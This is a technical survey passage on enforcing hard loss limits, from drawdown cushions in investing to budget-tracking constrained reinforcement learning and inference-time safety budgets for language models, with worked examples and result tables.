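Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, gives an exact test for whether a position is safe. The model has a fixed number of steps, one or more risky assets, and a known, bounded set of possible returns for each step. At each step the investor chooses how much money to put in each asset. Negative amounts are short positions, which gain when the price falls. If wealth is currently within the drawdown limit, it will still be within the limit after the step for every supported return if and only if

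worst supported loss + trading costs ≤ cushion.

The proof is short:

1. If wealth ends the step at or below its old peak, the floor has not moved. The limit holds exactly when wealth is at or above the old floor.
2. If wealth ends above its old peak, it sets a new peak and the drawdown is zero. Wealth is above the old floor in this case as well.
3. The limit therefore holds exactly when wealth is at or above the old floor, which the investor knows before the step.
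4. Wealth stays at or above that floor for every supported return exactly when the worst loss plus costs is no larger than the cushion.

The investor starts at a peak, with wealth inside the limit, and each position that passes the test keeps it there for the next step. Passing the test at every step therefore keeps wealth inside the limit on every supported path. Holding nothing always passes, so the investor always has a safe choice. The test rejects only positions that would break the limit for at least one supported return, whereas the Kelly and Cantelli conditions for chance constraints also reject some acceptable positions.

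This test depends only on the support of the return distribution, meaning the set of possible returns, so returns can depend on one another from step to step. The damage budgets of Castellano and colleagues also depend only on the support.

Suppose an investor with a 20% drawdown limit can trade one risky asset at no cost, and the asset returns between −10% and +10% per step. A position can lose at most a tenth of its value in one step, so the largest safe position is ten times the cushion.

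| Wealth | Peak | Floor | Cushion | Largest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| 90 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| 82 | 100 | 80 | 2 | 20 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 96 | 24 | 240 |

At the peak, the investor may borrow an amount equal to their wealth. If they do and the price falls by 10%, their wealth drops from 100 to 80. This is within the limit, but they can never hold the risky asset again, because any further loss would breach it. If they take only half the largest allowed position, each worst-case step uses up half the remaining gap between their wealth and 80, so they can always continue.

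With several assets, the worst loss depends on which returns can occur together. Suppose a step has only two possible outcomes: either shares fall by 10% and bonds gain 4%, or shares gain 8% and bonds fall by 6%. An investor with 100 in each loses 6 in the first case and gains 2 in the second, so a cushion of 6 is enough. An investor who knew only the range of returns for each asset would have to assume that both could have their worst returns at once, and would need a cushion of 16.

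Hsieh also proves that every safe position is the cushion multiplied by a position whose worst loss, including costs, is at most 1. The proof assumes that every nonzero position loses money for at least one supported return. Grossman and Zhou derived a cushion rule as the best strategy for a particular goal, but in Hsieh's model every strategy that guarantees the limit must scale its positions to the cushion, whatever its goal. The multiple may change from step to step.

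A constant fraction of wealth also fits this form, but the fraction has to be small enough to survive the worst return at every step. In the example, a fraction K loses at most 0.1K of wealth per step, so over ten steps it must satisfy

(1 − 0.1K)¹⁰ ≥ 0.8.

The largest permitted constant fraction is about 0.22, so the investor can hold only 22 at a peak of 100, while the cushion test allows 200. Over a hundred steps, this limit drops to about 0.022. The cushion test doesn't depend on the number of steps because the investor can reduce the position after each loss.

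### Choosing the best safe position

The test leaves the investor with a range of safe positions. Hsieh chooses among them by maximising expected final wealth, assuming that returns are independent from step to step and have known distributions.

At first sight, the best choice depends on both wealth and its peak. But if wealth, its peak and the position are all twice as large, every later amount is twice as large too and the drawdowns are the same. The investor therefore only needs to track the ratio z = W/M, which lies between 1 − D and 1. Let J_k(z) be the highest expected final wealth from step k onwards, as a multiple of the current peak. At the end, J_N(z) = z. Before that,

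J_k(z) = max E[M′ × J_{k+1}(W′/M′)],

where W′ and M′ are the next wealth and the next peak, again as multiples of the current peak, and the maximum is over all safe positions. Working backwards from the last step gives the best position for each ratio. Hsieh proves that no other safe strategy has higher expected final wealth, including strategies that use the full history of returns.

To see how the recursion works, suppose the return in the example is either +10%, with a probability of 60%, or −10%. With one step left, the largest position is best because the average return is positive. It gains an average of 2% of the position, or 20% of the cushion. With two steps left, an investor at a peak of 100 who holds 200 ends the first step with either 120 or 80. From 120, the largest position gains 4.8 on average, and from 80 the investor can no longer trade. Average final wealth is therefore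 0.6 × 124.8 + 0.4 × 80 = 106.88. The table gives the results for up to four steps.

| Steps | Best first position | Expected return | Best constant fraction's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 150 | 10.6% | 4.4% |

With four steps left, the best first position is smaller than the largest safe one. A loss on a position of 150 leaves a cushion of 5 for the remaining three steps, and that cushion is worth more on average than the extra gain from holding 200.

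Hsieh proves that the best cushion strategy has at least as high an expected return as a constant fraction that guarantees the same limit. With two or more steps, its expected return is strictly higher if the constant fraction makes money on average after costs. This is because a constant fraction can leave part of the cushion unused at the last step, when there is no later step to save it for.

Maximizing expected wealth is risky, even under a drawdown limit. In the three-step example, the strategy with the highest expected wealth loses money on 64% of paths and ends at the 20% drawdown limit on 78% of all paths. Its high average comes mainly from the 22% of paths with three gains in a row, which end at 172.8. An investor seeking long-run growth, like the one in Grossman and Zhou's model, would not risk the whole cushion in one step, because wealth can't grow again once the cushion is gone.

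### A test on stock and bond funds

Hsieh compared the two kinds of strategy using daily prices from January 2015 to July 2026 for SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks large US companies, and TLT, one that holds long-term US government bonds. Hsieh treated the resulting 2,910 pairs of daily returns as equally likely and the full set as the support, so the model included only combinations of returns that had occurred on the same day.

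The test covered periods of 21, 63 and 252 trading days and drawdown limits from 0% to 60% in steps of five percentage points. Each day, the investor paid costs of 0.005% of the position in each fund. For every period and limit, Hsieh computed the best constant fractions with linear programming and approximated the best cushion strategy with the recursion. Hsieh estimated the cushion strategy's expected return by averaging over 300,000 simulated paths and used a formula to calculate the exact expected return of the constant fractions.

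The cushion strategy had the higher expected return at every limit above zero. Over 21 and 63 days, it used nearly the same multiples of the cushion throughout, so a rule with fixed multiples would have done about as well. At a limit of zero, neither strategy could hold anything.

The constant fractions were an easy benchmark to beat because they had to keep losses within the limit even if the worst day occurred 252 times in a row. Under a 20% limit, an investor who held only a share fund whose worst day was a 10% fall could put at most about 0.9% of wealth in it. The test did not include a larger constant fraction with a small chance of breaking the limit, which investors would be more likely to compare with the cushion strategy in practice.

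The simulations also could not show whether the limit would hold in a real market. Hsieh drew the simulated returns from the same 2,910 days that defined the support, so no simulated day could be worse than the worst in the support, and the guarantee held automatically. Hsieh did not test the strategies on later data. The simulated days were independent, which removed the tendency of volatile days to cluster. The model charges no interest on borrowed money, although generous limits can allow a lot of borrowing. For example, if the worst daily return is −10%, a 60% drawdown limit allows an investor whose wealth is at its peak to hold a position worth six times that wealth.

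## Loss budgets that hold on every path in reinforcement learning

Hsieh's investor obeys a drawdown limit by never risking more than the cushion. A reinforcement learning agent can similarly obey a hard limit on total cost by tracking its remaining budget and avoiding any action that could later force it to exceed that budget.

### Why the agent must remember past damage

Castellano and colleagues use a small example to show that the agent needs to know more than its current state. An agent can go left or right. Going left earns 1, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the run with no further reward or damage. Suppose the agent may cause at most five units of damage on any path.

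The best policy goes left five times and then right, which earns 5. The agent has to count its left moves, because the state is the same every time. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the state, must go left with the same probability p on every visit. If p is above zero, the agent has a probability p⁶ of going left six times in a row, so the policy violates the hard bound however small p is. The only memoryless policy that satisfies the bound always goes right and earns nothing.

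A limit of 5 on expected damage does permit a useful memoryless policy, which goes left with probability 5/6. Its average reward and average damage are both 5, the same as for the counting policy. However, its damage varies between paths, exceeding 5 on about a third of them and 20 on about 2%, while the counting policy causes exactly 5 units on every path. The counting policy also meets the expected-damage limit, so the hard bound does not reduce average reward here.

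In a second version of the example, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. An agent that counts its steps must still stop after five lefts, but one that counts damage can continue until the fifth unit of damage, which takes at least five lefts and 8.3 on average.

Memory also makes a large difference in the ten-step example with a cap of 100. A policy that knows the step number but not its past losses can go fast on only one step, because two fast steps could lose 200, so it earns 12. With memory, the best plan is to go fast until the first loss and then go slow, as under the CVaR limit of 100. Compared with going fast throughout, which earns 30 units before losses, this plan gives up less than 1 unit and reduces the worst-path loss from 1,000 to 100. Mean loss falls only from 10 to about 9.6, because most paths with a loss had only one.

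McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policies without a memory of past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even with one state, two actions and two steps. They also prove that the agent never needs to randomise. A random policy that respects a hard bound chooses only among actions that are safe at that point, so the agent can always take the best of them. The delivery robot needed to randomise because its limit was on expected cost, which let it offset a dangerous trip with safe ones.

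### The smallest safe budget

Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget k* that makes an action a safe in a state s. Damage on each step is either 0 or 1, and the budget satisfies

k*(s, a) = max over s′ of [ 1(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ ranges over every next state with positive probability, and 1(s, a, s′) equals 1 if damage is possible during the transition to s′ and 0 otherwise. As before, the calculation uses the worst next state and the safest actions after it.

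Setting every budget to zero and applying the formula repeatedly gives the solution. Suppose a robot at a depot can take a harmless detour to its goal or drive undamaged to the top of a ramp. From there it can drive down to the goal or turn back to the depot, and either move may damage it.

| Action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot: take the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot: drive to the ramp | 0 | 0 | 1 |
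| Ramp: drive down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: turn back | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Further rounds leave the required budgets unchanged. Driving to the ramp is itself harmless but needs a budget of 1, because every way off the ramp may cause damage. If each attempt to leave could cause damage and still leave the robot stuck on the ramp, with no limit on failed attempts, the required budget would grow by 1 in every round and no finite budget would be enough.

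The calculation has to start from zero because adding the same number to every budget gives another solution to the formula. Castellano and colleagues prove that it then converges to the smallest safe budgets. A policy that sees the state and the remaining budget stays within the limit if and only if it never takes an action that needs more than the remaining budget. The calculation doesn't use reward, so a designer can rule out the unsafe actions first and then use any standard algorithm to maximise reward over the rest.

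*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar idea in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Whether a state is safe depends on the budget the agent has left when it gets there.

### Costs of any size

McMahan and Zhu extend budgets to costs of any size, including negative ones, and require the running total to stay within the budget at every step. They add the running total to the state. To keep the problem small, they work forwards from the start and include a combination of state and total only if the agent can reach it through actions that cannot exceed the budget. In the ten-step example with a cap of 100, the total is always 0 or 100, so the number of states at most doubles.

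With many different costs, the number of possible totals can become huge. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The general problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. A limit on expected cost is much easier to handle because a linear program can find the best policy.

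The approximate method rounds accumulated costs down so that fewer distinct totals occur. If the largest cost is not too big, the method quickly finds a policy with at least the optimal reward, but the policy may exceed the budget by a small margin the designer chooses. The designer can instead enforce the exact budget, but the guarantee on reward is then weaker.

The best achievable reward can also jump when the budget changes slightly. In the ten-step example, lowering the cap from 100 to 99 rules out every fast step and cuts the reward from 29.1 to 10. Raising it from 100 to 199 doesn't increase the reward, because a second loss would still push the total over the cap. Under a limit on mean loss, lowering the limit from 5 to 4.95 reduces the reward only from 20 to 19.9. A designer who sets a hard cap therefore needs to know the sizes of individual losses.

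### Sauté RL

Exact planning suits small problems with a known model. For larger ones, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to what a neural-network policy observes. The name is short for "safety augmented". The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone:

1. Start the budget z at the limit d.
2. After each step with cost c, replace z with (z − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor for cost.
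3. While z is zero or more, give the agent its ordinary reward.
4. Once z is negative, replace the reward with a penalty of n on every step.

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. With γ = 0.99, an agent that has used none of a budget of 10 can incur a cost of about 20 at step 70. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for the budget in their experiments, so it limited the undiscounted total cost.

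The guarantee holds when the penalty is infinite. Any policy with a positive probability of breaking the limit then has an infinite average penalty, so a policy with a finite average penalty must respect the limit with probability one. Training requires a finite n, and an agent can then do better on average by taking a small enough risk. Suppose the agent in the ten-step example has already lost 100, has one step left and receives a single penalty n if it breaks the limit. Going fast earns 2 more than going slow and has a 1% chance of breaking the limit, so it is better on average whenever n is below 200. If that chance were one in a million, going fast would be better whenever n was below 2 million.

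A finite penalty still limits the probability of a breach. In the ten-step example, the best safe plan earns 0.88 less than going fast throughout. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as that plan, so its breach probability is at most 0.88/n. This is a chance constraint rather than a hard bound, and it applies only if training finds the best policy. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal score approaches its infinite-penalty value as n grows, but they note that in some settings the policy for a large n may not approximate the safe policy well.

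The method was tested on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and navigation tasks. Each method was trained five times, and each trained policy was usually run 100 times. When the task was to swing up a single pendulum with a budget of 30, the versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC (three standard learning algorithms) that used the method stayed within the budget on every test path. The primal-dual versions of the same algorithms and CPO did not. Even 100 runs of one policy without a breach show with 95% confidence only that its breach probability is below about 3%.

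On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, CPO and the primal-dual method met the limit on average by prioritising the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The method based on Sauté had the best overall results. When the researchers hid the budget from the policy but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious and left part of its budget unused. Hiding the budget did little harm on the single pendulum, because all runs started from nearly the same position and had similar budgets at each moment.

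Making the penalty very large did not help. The table gives results on the double pendulum for different values of n.

| Penalty n | Mean reward | Mean cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even with a penalty of n = 0, the agent earned nothing more after it exceeded its budget, which usually deterred it from doing so. Paths with unusually high costs became rarer as n rose from 0 to 100 but more common again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, because the ordinary reward per step was at most about 1. The 95th percentile does not show these outliers, but a hard bound must hold for them too. Later work has tried to set the penalty automatically,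 and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2023 method that adapts it during training.

In one navigation task, a point robot had to reach a goal behind a large hazard, with a budget of 20. These figures come from paths collected during training:

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
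| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| Primal-dual TRPO | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The unconstrained agent already had a mean cost below 20, so meeting an expected-cost limit required little change in its behaviour. The CVaR method is a more demanding comparison, but about one in a hundred of its paths still had a cost of 33 or more. In separate tests after training, a few Sauté paths also broke the limit, and on a few others the agent gave up much of its reward to stay safe.

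### Raising the budget during training

Sauté does not prevent violations during training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) propose Simmer, which starts training with a small budget and gradually raises it to the intended one. They had noticed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training.

One version of Simmer follows a planned schedule and uses a feedback controller to correct the budget when costs stray from the plan. The other learns when to raise, lower or keep the budget. On the single pendulum, both versions had far fewer paths over the limit than Sauté alone, but they still had an initial burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues regard such a burst as inevitable without further assumptions about the environment, and they offer no provable guarantee. Simmer also needs more training data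 because it effectively learns a series of policies.

They also argue that tracking the budget helps under a limit on expected cost. Their example is a robot with two safe routes past a hazard that cross at one point. If it switches routes at the crossing, it spends too long in the hazard, so it needs to know which route it took to get there. In the experiments, adding the budget to the state made training with an expected-cost limit steadier. In theory, an optimal policy exists for an expected-cost limit without this memory, so the benefit probably comes from easier learning. With the budget in its state, the agent can see at every step how close it is to the limit, whereas costs in these tasks occur only occasionally.

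### Limits on the largest single cost

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO; Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limits the largest cost on any single step, which suits harms such as excess torque in a robot's joint. Standard methods work with sums, so SCPO rewrites the maximum as a sum. It includes the largest cost so far in the state and counts only increases in that maximum. If the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the largest cost, 7.

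SCPO then applies a trust-region update like CPO's to this sum. SCPO's guarantee covers only the expected maximum. On all-fast paths in the ten-step example, the largest single loss is 100 with a probability of 9.6% and zero otherwise. The expected maximum is therefore about 9.6, so the plan meets a limit of 10 even though nearly one path in ten includes a loss ten times that limit.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, acknowledge this weakness and add a multiple k of the variance of the maximum to its mean. If the sum is within the limit, the largest cost is too, with probability at least

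1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1),

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. This gives a high-probability bound, but it can be empty. In the ten-step example, the all-slow plan has no variance, so ψ is zero and the formula guarantees a probability of at least zero.

A related approach in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses the remaining budget, the time left and the current situation to set a new limit for each step.

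### Language models at inference time

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté's idea to text. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A second model assigns a safety cost to partial responses, and this cost is subtracted from a budget that starts at 10. The method, InferenceGuard, guides the choice of text without retraining the language model.

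InferenceGuard samples up to 128 or 512 continuations at a time, each 32 tokens long, and keeps the best-scoring quarter. A continuation that exhausts the budget gets a large penalty. In one version, a small additional network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be.

Ji and colleagues use the same argument as for Sauté to prove that an optimal policy with an infinite penalty and a finite average score is safe with probability one. They tested the method on prompts from a standard safety dataset with two language models, Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. In the table, a response counts as safe if its total cost is at most 10.

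| Model and method | Safe responses | Reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, unguided | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500 with a budget | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with predictor | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, unguided | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, beam search with a budget | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with predictor | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

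These are large improvements, but 9% of Alpaca's responses still broke a limit that should, in theory, hold almost surely. The theorem applies to an optimal policy, while InferenceGuard can choose only among the continuations it samples. If none is safe, it samples again, and after the last attempt it proceeds with the samples it has, even if they are all unsafe. It has no guaranteed safe fallback like the slow step in the ten-step example. A fixed refusal could serve as one if its cost were always zero.

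The safety rates also depend on the cost model, which guides the search and scores the result. A harmful response that the cost model misses would count as safe. The proof assumes costs are never negative, yet many average costs in the results are below zero. Ji and colleagues have not shown whether the guarantee extends to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

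### Budgets and drawdown cushions

A cost budget and a drawdown cushion both measure how much more an agent may lose. Both shrink after a loss, but they respond differently to gains. An investor who starts with 100 could face either a 20% drawdown limit or a cap of 20 on total losses.

| Event | Wealth | Cushion | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Lose 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain 10 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
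| Gain 10 | 110 | 22 | 10 |
| Lose 15 | 95 | 7 | −5 (limit broken) |

The first gain restores the cushion in full. The second sets a new peak, which raises the floor from 80 to 88, so the cushion grows by only 2. Neither gain restores any of the loss budget, so the final loss breaks the cap even though it stays well within the drawdown limit. The drawdown limit allows an investor to alternate losses and gains of 10 forever, while the cap requires them to stop after two losses.

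McMahan and Zhu's negative costs fall between the two. In their example, a vehicle uses fuel on the road and regains it at filling stations. Such a budget can recover like a cushion, but its floor doesn't rise when the agent does well. Because the total can now fall, it may end within the limit after exceeding it earlier, so the agent has to check every step. To enforce a drawdown limit, the agent would also have to track its highest point so far.

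For most agents outside finance, a budget that only shrinks is better for limiting harm. Delivering more parcels doesn't repair a wall that a delivery robot has dented. If successful deliveries could refill the budget, a more productive robot would be allowed to do more damage. A budget with refills suits battery charge or fuel. A drawdown limit is suitable only when gains and losses are measured in the same unit and the designer wants to protect past gains, as with the performance of an agent that continues to learn after deployment.

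A budget that never refills is a problem for an agent that runs indefinitely. Once the agent has used up the budget, it can take only actions that are certain to cause no harm, and there may be none. The designer can grant a new budget each day or each run, but this limits only the harm within each period. An agent may also use the whole budget if harm brings reward. In the left-right example, the best policy causes all five permitted units of damage on every path.

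### Learning without breaking the limit

No algorithm can guarantee that a learner without prior knowledge will never break a hard limit while it explores. Two environments can be identical except that one action is harmless and useful in the first but causes a loss above the limit in the second. The agent cannot tell them apart until it tries the action, which breaks the limit if it is in the second environment. An agent that never tries the action stays safe but cannot discover that it is useful in the first. An agent that knows nothing about any action cannot know which first step is safe. Zhao, Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation when the limit applies to each step's cost.

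Such an agent can still limit how often it takes unsafe actions. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a set of machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The agent tries them at random and permanently drops any machine that causes damage. It never drops a safe one, and each unsafe machine causes damage at most once. A machine that causes damage with probability μ on each trial is dropped after 1/μ trials on average. Three unsafe machines with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1% therefore account for at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 trials on average. These limits are useful only when a single damaging event is tolerable.

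Some kinds of prior knowledge let an agent stay within a budget from the start of learning. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), the agent knows how much of its resource budget each intervention will use before choosing it, and doing nothing uses none. Removing the interventions that would exceed the remaining budget keeps the agent within it, however little the agent has learned. The same method cannot guarantee that a patient's blood sugar stays safe, because that depends on random future events.

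In the ten-step example, the agent needs to know only that slow steps are safe and that no fast step can lose more than 100. It can then stay within the cap of 100 from its first path by going fast until a loss occurs and slow afterward. But this guarantee applies to each path separately. Over a thousand training paths, the agent would incur about 96 losses on average, totaling about 9,600. To cap the total loss across training at 100, the designer would have to give the agent one budget for all thousand paths, and the agent could never go fast again after its first loss.

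## When a hard bound protects better than an expected-cost penalty

A large enough expected-cost penalty can keep an agent away from a dangerous action, so a hard bound isn't always necessary. But the penalty has to grow as the loss becomes rarer, which makes it impractical for very rare losses.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a risky action earns g more than a safe one and has a probability p of causing a loss L. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the risky action gains g and costs λpL on average. The agent avoids it only if

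λ > g / (pL).

In the ten-step example, a fast step earns 2 more than a slow one and has a 1% chance of losing 100, so the penalty weight λ must exceed 2 to deter the agent from taking it. If the chance is 0.0001, λ must exceed 200, and if it is one in a million, 20,000. For any λ, the agent will still risk a loss L to gain g if the probability of the loss is below g/(λL). A hard bound of 50 on the total loss excludes fast steps at all of these probabilities.

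Using a very large penalty weight λ instead of a hard bound would also heavily penalize small, certain losses. At λ = 200, the agent would give up 199 units of reward to avoid a certain loss of 1. A hard bound of 50 on the loss would let it accept that loss.

A penalty can also miss the best compromise. *Vulcan* (2018) presents a planning algorithm for problems with a limit on the probability of failure. In one of its examples, the agent has three actions, and the one with intermediate risk is the best that the limit allows. No penalty makes the agent choose it, because the agent takes the riskiest action if the penalty for failure is below 125 and the safest if it is above 125.

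Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, prove that no single penalty weight λ gives the same optimal policy as their worst-case constraint for all rewards and costs. For one known problem, a suitable λ may still exist. In the ten-step example with a cap of 50, any λ above 2 gives the same all-slow plan as the hard bound. With a cap of 100, no λ works, because the best plan is to go fast until the first loss and slow afterwards, but under a penalty on cost, a fast step is worth the same before and after a loss.

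Zimmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on language models. They trained a small student model to solve maths problems with the help of a larger teacher model. Rewarding only the final answer taught the student to reach correct answers through faulty steps, so they also assigned a cost to each token that the teacher gave a low probability. Under a penalty on average cost, a lot of routine text can offset one bad step. Their constraint instead limits the running average cost at every point in the response, and a response that breaks it gets a fixed penalty. The table gives results on one set of school maths problems, with another language model judging the reasoning.

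| Training method | Correct answers | Responses within the cost limit | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 76.2% | 1.0% | 64.4% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 66.7% | 84.3% | 58.7% |
| Worst-case constraint | 76.1% | 83.9% | 65.8% |

The constraint kept nearly all the correct answers and most of the compliance, while each penalty lost one or the other. However, the gain in valid reasoning was small, and a much stricter constraint reduced correct answers to 67.4%. Nearly all responses met the constraint during training, but only about 80% did on new problems. The constraint also allows a larger cost on a single token as a response gets longer. If the first 99 tokens have zero cost, the hundredth can have a cost 100 times the permitted average.

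### Penalties on breaking the limit

A penalty for exceeding the limit, rather than for each unit of cost, can reproduce a hard bound exactly, but only if the problem is finite and every possible violation has a known minimum probability.

Let the agent observe its remaining budget. If it breaks the limit, it pays a single penalty n and the run ends. Let G be the most that any policy can earn above the best safe policy, and let q be the smallest breach probability of any unsafe policy. Then n > G/q is enough:

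1. An unsafe policy scores at most the best safe reward plus G − nq.
2. If n > G/q, this is less than the best safe reward.
3. Safe policies never pay the penalty, so their scores don't change.
4. The policy with the highest score is therefore the best safe policy.

A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest breach probability among the unsafe ones. Randomised policies can have breach probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, but q doesn't need to cover them, because the penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which randomising never helps.

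In the ten-step example with a cap of 100, G is about 0.88 and q is about 0.00009, so a penalty of about 9,500 is enough. The true threshold is only 200, as found earlier for Sauté RL, and it rises as losses become rarer. A designer who knows only that the chance is above zero can't be sure that any particular finite penalty is large enough. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that an infinite penalty is always enough for an agent that tracks its accumulated cost.

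Without randomness in the environment, a fixed policy breaks the limit either always or never, so q is 1. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study this case for systems that must never enter a failure state. They prove that a finite penalty is enough if failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, and that larger penalties also work. The delay matters because the agent discounts future penalties. If failure comes T steps after it has become unavoidable, the required penalty grows in proportion to 1/γᵀ. For a delay of 100 steps, this factor is 2.7 when γ is 0.99 and about 38,000 when γ is 0.9. A designer can therefore use a much smaller penalty by applying it as soon as failure becomes unavoidable.

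The required penalty also depends on how the designer rewards the agent. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If only the target orbit earned a reward, any positive penalty was enough. If the satellite earned a reward of 1 whenever it was near the right height, even at a dangerous speed, the penalty had to be 111.

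Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider random environments in which some unsafe states can be unavoidable. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability isn't zero. A sufficient penalty is

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, D is the longest average time before a run ends, and C is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, D is 20 steps and C is 0.01, the penalty is 2,200. It grows without limit as C approaches zero. In tests on a small grid with lava, larger penalties also made learning slower.

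All these results assume that training finds the optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network estimates the values, because the network's estimates for safe and doomed states are not independent. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for varied behaviour. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, with this bonus, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within any chosen tolerance, but not exactly safe.

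The shape of the penalty also matters. Belouadah and colleagues note that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually enforce the constraint exactly only if the coefficient is infinite. In the ten-step example with a limit of 5 on mean loss, a squared penalty with coefficient ρ leads to a mean loss of 5 + 1/ρ, which is above the limit for any finite ρ. A penalty proportional to the excess gives exactly 5 for any coefficient above 2. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that large coefficients make training noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

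### The case for a hard bound

The case for a hard bound has four premises: the loss is irreversible, losses compound, there is only one deployment, and the agent always has a safe action.

Irreversibility matters because a limit on the mean lets good runs offset bad ones. The owner of a delivery robot can use earnings from other trips to replace a broken parcel, but not a person's life. Ordinary reward often fails to reflect this difference. Suppose a loss in the ten-step example destroys the agent, and its objective counts only the reward it then misses. The agent can miss at most 27, so a 1% chance of destruction lowers its expected reward by at most 0.27, much less than the 2 it gains from going fast. It therefore goes fast on every step, and 9.6% of runs end in its destruction. A penalty equal to the agent's replacement cost would correct this. A hard bound is more useful if no one can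 put a price on the loss, or if the loss is so rare that λ would have to be enormous.

Compounding makes the average misleading even when every loss is recoverable. Suppose a bettor stakes all their wealth each round on a bet that multiplies it by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% a round and reaches 2.65 times its starting value after 20 rounds, but a typical path with ten wins and ten losses ends at 11% of the starting value. The bettor can fix this without a hard bound by following the Kelly rule and staking a sixth of their wealth each round, so that wealth grows on typical paths too. Compounding is therefore a reason not to maximise average wealth, but it supports a hard bound only if there is some level of wealth from which the bettor couldn't recover.

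Whether the mean is informative also depends on the number of agents deployed. Ten thousand independent agents that go fast throughout lose 100,000 in total on average, with a standard deviation of only about 3,100, so their owner can plan for the loss. An owner with a single agent loses either nothing or at least 100. However, having many agents makes the total predictable only if their losses are largely independent. If all the agents run the same faulty software, they may all fail on the same day, leaving the owner in much the same position as with one agent.

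A safe action must also exist in every state that the agent can reach. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that hasn't yet hit an obstacle but is moving too fast to stop. The limit must therefore keep the agent from entering such states. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe whatever happens next. Outside this set, no policy can satisfy a constraint that must hold with probability one.

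Methods that stay safe while they learn often assume that the agent knows a safe policy at the start. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) makes this assumption for limits on expected cost and notes that doing nothing is often such a policy. Doing nothing is safe for a trading program that holds no positions, but a drone in flight falls if it switches off its motors.

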